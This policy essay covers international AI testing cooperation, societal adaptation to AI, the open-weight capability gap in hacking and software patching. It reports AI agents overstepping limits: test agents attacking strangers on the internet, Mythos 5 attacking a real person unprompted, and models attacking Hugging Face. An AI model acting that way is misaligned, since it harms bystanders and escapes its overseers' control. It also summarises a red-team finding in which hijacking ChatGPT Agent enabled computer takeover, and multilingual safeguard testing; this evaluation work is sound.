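There is a reasonable case for this change of subject, since most countries have no frontier developer and will never run a cyber range. Their governments have more reason to worry about whether their citizens can afford AI and whether it works in their languages. But a summit meant to satisfy almost everyone is poorly suited to deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

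Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies that year, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to pursue common safety standards, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so any standard it agreed would cover the countries where most frontier developers are based, but having both countries at the table will also make agreement difficult.

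### The International AI Safety Report

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is probably the *International AI Safety Report*. The countries there agreed to support a review of the evidence on frontier AI, due before the next summit. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, to lead the review. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limits the reviewers to summarising existing research, without recommending policies. Britain provides their support staff.

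An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in time for the Seoul summit. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, which appeared shortly before the Paris summit. Representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations and the EU advised them, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio and colleagues later published the 2026 edition.

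The ban on recommendations is a strength because governments that would never agree on a law can still nominate experts to the same panel. The UK government said the interim report highlights both consensus and disagreement among experts. A government that cannot afford a testing institute can use the report to check a developer's claims about its own model.

But a government can accept every finding in the report and still do nothing. An annual review also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, and by December AI models had broken into Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest simulated network. The shorter updates that Bengio's team has published between editions help, but the team still has to wait for others to do the research, so the report cannot replace an institute that tests a new model in the week before its launch.

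### How the institutes work together

The network of institutes first met in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany takes part only through the EU, and China and India are not members.

In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the narrower job of agreeing on how to measure what models can do, without deciding how governments should respond. Britain coordinated the network in 2026.

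Members take part for different reasons. The American agency NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it wanted technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes Chinese membership unlikely. China's absence is a loss for the science, since Chinese companies release many of the most capable open-weight models and Chinese testers could help show how those models behave in Chinese.

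#### Ten languages, two models

An early joint exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Every member took part except the United States. The testers chose two open-weight models and ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get round a model's safety training. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grading.

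The models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. Grading errors could easily hide weak safeguards. If a model gives a dangerous answer in Telugu and the grader wrongly marks it as a refusal, the testers will report that the safeguard worked.

The exercise also showed that translation affects what a test measures. A fraud that makes sense in London may involve a kind of bank account that hardly anyone in Kenya has, so a literal translation would measure very little. The testers concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture and clearer instructions for the people who check the answers. An institute working alone would struggle to do this in ten languages, so the exercise is good evidence that the network is valuable. It is weaker evidence about the safety of current models, because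 the two models tested are now old.

#### The July 2026 guidance

If institutes in London and Tokyo both test Heron and report success rates of 55% and 40%, a minister will want to know why the results differ. Tokyo may have used worse instructions, fewer attempts or a stricter grader. The network's first guidance document is meant to make such differences easier to explain.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks testers to decide exactly what they are measuring before they start. "Cyber ability" is too vague, for example, because a model might be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. Testers should then look for an existing test that measures what they have chosen, is hard enough to separate the best models from one another, and is unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

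Testers should grade every model's answers in the same way. But they may give models different instructions to find out the most each one can do, since instructions that suit one model may confuse another. They should record every change to the instructions and its effect on the results. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its decisions.

A new testing company could avoid many mistakes by following this advice. But the guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, mainly multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The members left out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human novice, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. They also left most of the problems specific to testing AI agents to other publications. The guidance therefore contains little about the tests that have produced the most worrying results,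 including the British cyber ranges and the study of Mythos 5's attacks on strangers.

The members started with the easier tests because new evaluators are likely to run those first. They reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego in December 2025 and finished the document in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. That was quick for ten governments, but OpenAI and Anthropic released several new models during those seven months.

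#### Questions the members have not settled

After San Diego, the members listed five open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Three of the institutes have since published papers on one question each, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, such as a bank's customer service agent, when most tests cover only the model inside it. The agent may have access to customers' accounts, which makes a mistake more serious than the same mistake in a chat window. The institute recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring how the system reached a result as well as whether it succeeded.

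Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons or techniques for bypassing safeguards. Critics have asked the American government for a similar approach.

The French institute suggests that testers who lack time, staff or computing power first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then run a small test and test more thoroughly only if it finds something. A small test may miss an ability that only appears with more effort, so testers should state clearly how much effort they put into looking for it.

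The members have not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be, or on whether every test needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the thing it measures could lead to real-world harm. They plan to work on AI agents next. That work is urgent because agents caused the most serious incidents of summer 2026, including one during a test that the network's coordinator ran.

### Britain and the United States as testing partners

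The most detailed cooperation happens between pairs of institutes. Britain and the United States signed a partnership in April 2024, and their institutes later jointly tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems. Both companies then made security improvements, according to NIST (2025).

OpenAI reports, for example, that American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. By combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent, an attacker could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is better evidence of the partnership's value than a joint statement would be, although OpenAI might have fixed a flaw as quickly if one institute had reported it alone.

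The two institutes have also assessed Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They did not need an agreement with its developer, Moonshot, because anyone can download the model. Joint testing of open-weight models is therefore less easily disrupted than joint testing before release, but criminals can download these models as soon as the testers can.

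### America first in the queue

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) noted that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

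The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico described it as being about who tested first, but some later accounts, including Butcher's, describe an order that blocked British testing altogether. The difference may matter little to a tester who needs access before the launch. If the Americans finish on Monday and the company releases the model on Tuesday, the British have no time to test it before release.

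Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, and said only certain American organisations could use it. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House wanted those models withheld from Britain too.

The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The British institute had tested many American models before release, so either the policy was new or American testers had quietly been going first.

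The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government will want its power stations and banks to find their weaknesses before anyone else does. But letting a few dozen British government testers use a model is very different from releasing it. Their findings could also help American defenders, since both countries rely on much of the same software. The British institute's security would have been a stronger reason for caution, because in July its test agents attacked strangers on the internet. The official did not mention that, at least in the published reports.

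The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. According to Butcher, the newspaper said that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had privately lobbied for the reversal. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times. In November the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, and it also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Those tests are better evidence of resumed access than the newspaper report is.

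The episode did limited damage, which the two governments quickly repaired. But Britain had to lobby because it had no agreement to appeal to. Although the network's members have agreed on how to test a model, they have never agreed that any of them has a right to access one.

The Bletchley statement would not have helped Britain much, since it gave the leading role to the developer's home government. But it did say that governments would plan to share their results with countries where people would use the model. So Britain could reasonably have asked Washington for its test results on Mythos 5.1, even without access to the model, though nobody outside the two governments knows whether it did.

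### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Two initiatives in November 2026 tried to go further. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

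The shared alerts are the most useful part. The summer's incidents involved several companies' models and crossed from one organisation to another, so an early warning from one developer might have helped the rest. The signatories promised less on testing than the group at Bletchley had three years earlier. A company can skip outside testing of its next model without breaking its commitment if it decides that such testing is not "appropriate".

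Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN includes the countries that the network leaves out. But the Secretary-General cannot require them to act, and a year is very little time for almost 200 governments to negotiate a framework.

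### Should cooperation stay voluntary?

Voluntary cooperation has kept the United States involved. The Trump administration opposes binding international rules on AI, but its institute still hosted the San Diego meeting and worked on the network's guidance. A treaty that drove American testers away would lose their expertise and probably their access to models.

Testing methods also change too fast for a treaty. If diplomats had written Zero Energy into an agreement, they would now have to renegotiate it, whereas scientists can build another test. Scientists can also admit that a method does not work, which is harder for a government legally committed to using it.

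The case for binding agreements rests mainly on what happened to the voluntary ones. Governments did not produce the thresholds they had promised in Seoul, and nobody had to explain why. A request from the US government was enough to interrupt British testing. Voluntary promises are also weakest when they matter most, because a company or country that is ahead in a race has the most to lose by waiting for a test. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing, seemingly for these reasons.

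But a binding agreement covers only the countries that join it. If the United States and China stayed out, oversight of most frontier developers would be left to their own governments. The EU can still regulate some of them because they want to sell in Europe, and it has done so with an ordinary law. Enforcement would be difficult even if both countries joined. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model's measured ability depends on how hard testers try to bring it out, and a government could test its own companies' models less thoroughly than its rivals'.

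Governments would do better to start with a narrow duty that does not depend on test scores. They could agree to warn one another within a fixed time when an AI system causes a serious incident that could affect other countries. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the countries that signed it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, without having to agree on how to design a reactor.

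The comparison is imperfect because radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power station before Moscow admitted anything, while an AI company may be the only one that knows what its model has done. The EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A government cannot warn others about an incident it doesn't know about, so an international duty to warn would work only if each country first required its own developers to report incidents.

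## The proposal to adapt society as well as models

Testing rules, audits and release restrictions apply to a model or the company that makes it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that such measures would become less effective over time, and that governments should also adapt the parts of society that a model might harm.

One reason to adapt society as well as models is that training is getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had. A government can monitor a few large companies, but monitoring every small firm would be impractical, and Bernardi and colleagues think it would also be undesirable.

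Safeguards can also fail or disappear. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. Safeguards that work can block useful requests along with harmful ones. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses can't help medical students who ask about them.

Countries already divide their effort this way on climate change, cutting emissions and building flood defences for the warming they fail to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

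### A fake recording before an election

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has a wider impact. One of their examples is election manipulation. Suppose a company trains a model that can imitate any voice and releases it to the public. A week before an election, an activist uses it to make a recording in which a candidate tells supporters that polling day has moved. Some of them believe it and miss the vote. This may change who wins, or the losing side may refuse to accept the result.

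The measures available at the first two links apply to the model. The company could train the model to refuse to imitate politicians, add a watermark (a hidden signal that marks the audio as synthetic), or release the model gradually. These measures don't help if the activist has another model without them.

Adaptation starts at the third link, the harmful use, which avoidance measures make rarer. A government can make election interference a crime, and social media platforms can require proof that each account belongs to a human, so that one activist cannot spread the recording from a thousand accounts. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters people, though it will not deter an activist in a country that refuses to prosecute.

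Defence measures are meant to stop the fake recording from misleading people once it exists. Cameras and editing software can record where a file came from, platforms can detect and label synthetic audio, and public campaigns can teach voters to be suspicious. The campaigns may also make it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake, because voters who have learned to doubt recordings are more likely to believe the politician. Bernardi and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call the "liar's dividend".

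Remedies reduce the damage once voters have been misled. Officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. A rerun is expensive, and a losing party might demand one by exaggerating the effect of a fake that hardly anyone heard.

The framework is most useful as a checklist. An election authority that goes through the five links may notice that it has plans for detecting fakes but none for responding if a fake deceives voters. But Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is effective. They chose their examples (the others are cyberterrorism and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers) to help people think of ideas.

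### Choosing measures and checking that they work

Bernardi and colleagues propose a three-step cycle for choosing measures. A society identifies and assesses a risk, works out possible responses, then puts the best ones in place and measures their effect. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

Government testing belongs to the first step, along with other sources of information. In the election example, officials could learn from a register of large training runs that a powerful voice model was coming. A test before release could show how many listeners it fooled. After release, usage data could show whether political campaigns were using it, and incident reports could show how often people made fakes with it.

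In the second step, researchers compare the cost of each response and its effect on legitimate uses, ideally through controlled trials. Sometimes the best response does not exist yet, just as airbags did not exist when cars first became common.

Good ideas often stall at the third step. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on organisations that do not know what to do, lack the money or staff to do it, or need other countries to act at the same time. They think AI makes this harder because it changes quickly and its role in a particular harm is often difficult to trace.

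The paper ends with nine recommendations, most of them at least partly for governments. It recommends that governments fund research that measures AI risks, secure access for outside evaluators, set up incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. They should also teach the public what AI can do, consider making some harmful uses criminal, and encourage companies to build defensive AI. Other recommendations are to cooperate across borders and pay for adaptation, perhaps by creating bodies that probe society for weak points as hackers probe a network. The remaining recommendation is for companies to release models in stages, so that everyone else has time to prepare.

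The nine recommendations are sensible, but they don't include cost estimates or an order of priority, so a government that agreed with all of them still wouldn't know what to fund first. Governments have since made the most progress on the recommendations about gathering information, such as testing and incident reports, which are also the cheapest.

### How long defenders have

The time available to prepare for a capability depends on how quickly it spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. She proposes using this period to prepare, rather than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading.

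A policy can target the current frontier, which moves every year, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Restrictions on a fixed capability get harder to enforce because reproducing that capability takes less money and computing power each year. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of soil is a suspect. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

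Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. Evaluators can also lengthen it by recognising dangerous capabilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. For example, they can run trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the buffer for hacking by matching open-weight models with the oldest closed models that did equally well. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short hacking tasks, a gap of four months. On simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

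A newer comparison gives a similar result. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The buffer for that level of skill was therefore 148 days, or just under five months.

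Other estimates cover different tests and models. Barry estimates the gap in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI has estimated the gap in general ability, as has Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Estimate | Ability compared | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
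| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release dates |

### What the average hides

The gap changes from week to week. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the model was 64 days behind on Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. An estimate made on the day of a release will therefore look worse for defenders than one made a month later.

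The measured gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely explanation is that public questions end up in the models' training data. If so, open-weight models are less capable than their public scores suggest, and results from private tests such as the British institute's deserve more weight.

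An average is a poor guide to how long any particular jump will take to spread. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The weights of Kimi's next version, which matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges, were public less than four months later, sooner than that gap might have suggested.

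The buffer also has no exact start or end. A developer may have a capability for months before releasing a model, so its staff and early partners can start preparing sooner than a hospital that learns about it from the news. The buffer can end early for an attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards. That attacker does not have to wait for an open-weight model, though the developer can watch for the misuse and close the account.

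When the open-weight model arrives, it is often cheaper as well as unguarded. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt on a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

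The gap between closed and open-weight models can also be measured by the length of task they can complete. The British institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If the best closed model can complete a task that takes an expert ten hours, the best open-weight model can complete one that takes between three and a half and five and a half. The newest closed models have exceeded this trend, so the real difference may be larger.

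For most organisations, though, the number of months matters more than the difference in skill. A hospital that sets its budget once a year may be unable to buy anything new within five months.

### Whether a model can recognise misuse

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that making the models themselves safe, though it looks attractive when the buffer is this short, mostly cannot work against misuse because the model lacks the information it would need.

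A phishing email may say only that a project deadline has moved and the details are in the attachment. Colleagues send each other such emails every day. The attachment, which the model never sees, is what makes this one criminal. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. Likewise, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology.

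Developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but that would not stop a criminal from asking a model for an ordinary email, because the request breaks no rule that the model could enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mainly protect the places where attacks arrive, for example with email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. A developer can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it far more information than a single prompt. They think adversarial testing is still useful, mainly as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer gains nothing by discovering a dangerous use that it can't prevent.

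Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept some safeguards in the model, but they disagree about how much to expect from them.

Events since 2024 have weakened the argument from context, which works best for a single email or answer. An agent that breaks into a company's network and copies the customer records has information about nearly the whole crime. It may still be unable to tell whether the company hired someone to test its security, and a criminal can claim that the company did. Having the context also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real person without being asked to, despite having plenty of evidence that the person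 was real. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers this kind of model failure less well than misuse.

Some model-level measures may keep working even after a model is openly released. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard. But the safeguard might not last if someone trains the model further.

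### Restricting models or strengthening defences

Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access to models is brittle because protection depends on one barrier. If a technical breakthrough makes training much cheaper, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it has no other defenses ready.

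They call a government restriction extraordinary to the extent that it tries to prevent harm that has not happened, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 did all three. Keeping dangerous models from spreading for years would require much more extensive restrictions, including limits on open-weight releases and perhaps on the movement of researchers.

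The proposal's main historical example is the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems and paying people who reported flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. The American government did restrict encryption software, but courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

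The history is less reassuring than it sounds, because much damage came before the improvements. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this and say earlier government help might have reduced the harm. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced models may help in the short run.

They explain why governments still neglect resilience. A president can restrict one company with a letter, but strengthening thousands of hospitals and water companies requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which they think the American government handles badly. Restrictions are also more satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that created the risk.

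### Harms too fast or too severe to absorb

The most serious objection to relying on adaptation is that societies usually learn from harm that has already happened. Bernardi notes in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* that road deaths began to fall only around 1970, decades after cars became common. Seat belts, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving helped, but many people died before governments adopted them. An engineered pandemic could kill millions in its first year. People who lose control of a very capable AI system might get no chance to apply what they learned.

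Remedies are almost useless in such cases, because an insurer can repay stolen money but no compensation can make up for a pandemic. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, adds that even developers do not know what abilities the next model will have. Governments may therefore face threats that nobody has thought of and for which they can hardly prepare.

This objection has a good answer for pandemics, because society can prepare before the harm occurs and much of that preparation works against any virus. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many strains. All of these would help in a natural outbreak, even if no terrorist ever used AI. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can disrupt the plan, for instance by screening DNA orders.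 These measures reduce the danger but do not remove it, so they are a poor reason to drop safeguards on biological questions.

The objection is much stronger for loss of control. Toner leaves it out of her argument because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual version, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions until nobody can supervise them. They suggest limits on automation and human approval for decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. Such rules can work while people can still take back control of those decisions. But they also suggest making sure that AI systems do what people want, which requires work on the models themselves. Adaptation can at most delay loss of control, so the model-level measures have to succeed.

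### A window that may be too short

Even for ordinary misuse, preparation may take longer than the buffer lasts. Toner admits that overhauling the security of power and water companies could be extremely difficult. A new technique might also make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with no warning period. If several threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she would be pessimistic about society's chances.

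Supporters of adaptation can answer that a short buffer is a bigger problem for restrictions, which would then achieve almost nothing. It is probably best to use both, delaying the spread of a dangerous capability where doing so has few drawbacks and using the delay to build defences. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to have accepted part of this. In June 2026 they urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine the capabilities to well-meaning users.

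A rush of serious software flaws in October 2026 tested that preparation and strained emergency responders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw the strain as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but a few weeks of coping is weak evidence of what would happen if the strain lasted a year.

### Who pays for adaptation

When a developer saves money by skipping a safeguard, others have to pay for protection, such as a bank that adds a login check. Across every bank, school and election authority, these costs could amount to a large subsidy to AI companies. Adaptation may also give the companies less reason to make safer products, if they expect everyone else to cope.

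Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost but see no legal way to make them. They suggest, among other things, requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. This follows a principle from the economics of law that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which is sometimes the developer and sometimes another party, such as a bank.

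The objection is therefore mainly about who should pay, and a government could answer much of it by charging developers a levy to fund defences for hospitals and schools. The levy would be harder to collect from a foreign company that publishes its weights and earns nothing from most of their users.

### The evidence on resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses resilience alongside technical safeguards without ranking them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights three parts of resilience: stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report concludes that both layered safeguards and resilience measures will be necessary.

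That endorsement is cautious, since the same report found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt large claims for adaptation and to pay for trials. Researchers have begun to treat adaptation as a subject in its own right. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists societal resilience as one of four research areas, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control.

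### Britain's grants and its resilience team

Britain was early to fund such research. It announced a grant programme at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and named 20 winners in April 2025. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 300 teams applied. Over 150 reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the winners. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the programme cost at most £4 million. By comparison, the AI alignment research fund that the institute runs with partners had reached £27 million by February 2026.

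Several of the projects are clearly about adapting society. The Alan Turing Institute set out to study how AI-generated falsehoods could turn a security incident into public disorder. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is a partner in work on AI in dangerous industries. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham proposed ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Other projects deal with hospitals, local government and training for union members.

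Other winners study the AI systems themselves, such as how agents compete and cooperate in games and how AI should choose between options that are hard to compare. This may be good research, but it isn't adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it. Because the budget was so small, funding this work left less money for the institutions that will have to cope with AI.

The institute expected the projects to produce "crucial insights" within 12 months, a period that ended in April 2026. By late October, AISI had published no overall account of the results on its blog, although individual teams may have published their own. A year is longer than any of the recent estimates of the buffer for hacking, so research on this timetable can help people prepare only if it begins before a capability appears.

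The institute also has a Societal Resilience team, which it introduced in the summer of 2025. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team four priorities:

- Overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid, where a wrong answer could cause a widespread failure.
- Emotional dependence on chatbots with human-like features, especially among young and vulnerable people.
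- Fraud and other crime, which AI can make more convincing and carry out on a larger scale.
- Financial instability, which could follow if many AI agents made connected trading decisions and sold at the same time.

The team chose harms that current or near-term models could cause and that it could realistically track. This choice makes its work practical but leaves the objection about pandemics and loss of control largely unanswered. The team plans to map how people use AI, measure who is vulnerable, build monitoring systems and test possible solutions. This is close to the cycle Bernardi and colleagues proposed.

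The institute's published work is most advanced on the early steps. It has analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what tasks people give the agents. It has developed a way to measure how much text-based models help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. It has also built a five-language test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, which is relevant to emotional dependence. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, also covers research on resilience.

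All of this work measures the problem, and the institute has not yet shown that anything it recommended reduced fraud, dependence on chatbots or the risk of a market crash. Fraud would be the easiest to test first, because banks already track the losses. A bank could show a new warning to a random half of its customers and compare how much each half lost to fraud over the next six months.

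## Defending software before attackers have the same models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing instead of offering it to the public, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before criminals had anything as capable. The plan relies on this delay, called the adaptation buffer, which recent estimates for hacking put at four to seven months. The work that follows finding a flaw can easily take longer than that.

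### From a flaw to a fix

Suppose a researcher asks a model to examine a program that hospitals use to book appointments, and the model reports a flaw that would let a stranger read patients' records. Models also report flaws that do not exist, so someone has to confirm this one, ideally by building an attack that works on a test copy. The researcher then tells the program's developers privately and agrees to an embargo, a promise not to publish the details until a fix is ready. The developers write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and then every hospital has to install it.

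Releasing a patch is dangerous because anyone can compare the patched program with the old one and work out where the flaw was. A hospital that takes a month to install the patch is probably in more danger during that month than it was before the release, when only a few people knew about the flaw.

AI has sped up the search for software flaws far more than their repair. PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, depends on a small group of developers for its security. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, they published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). AI tools help the team sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

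### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The US government tried to speed up several of these steps in Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also set up the classified tests of frontier models. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs come first, and help distribute the patches.

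The clearinghouse could prevent a lot of wasted effort. Without it, five companies may scan the same popular program and send its developers five reports of the same flaw, while nobody examines the software that runs a town's water pumps. But the clearinghouse cannot force developers to write a patch or anyone to install it.

It would also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, which any foreign intelligence service would like to steal. Another problem is that the order names the National Security Agency as one of the Treasury's partners. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. A developer in Europe might reasonably hesitate before reporting a flaw to the agency.

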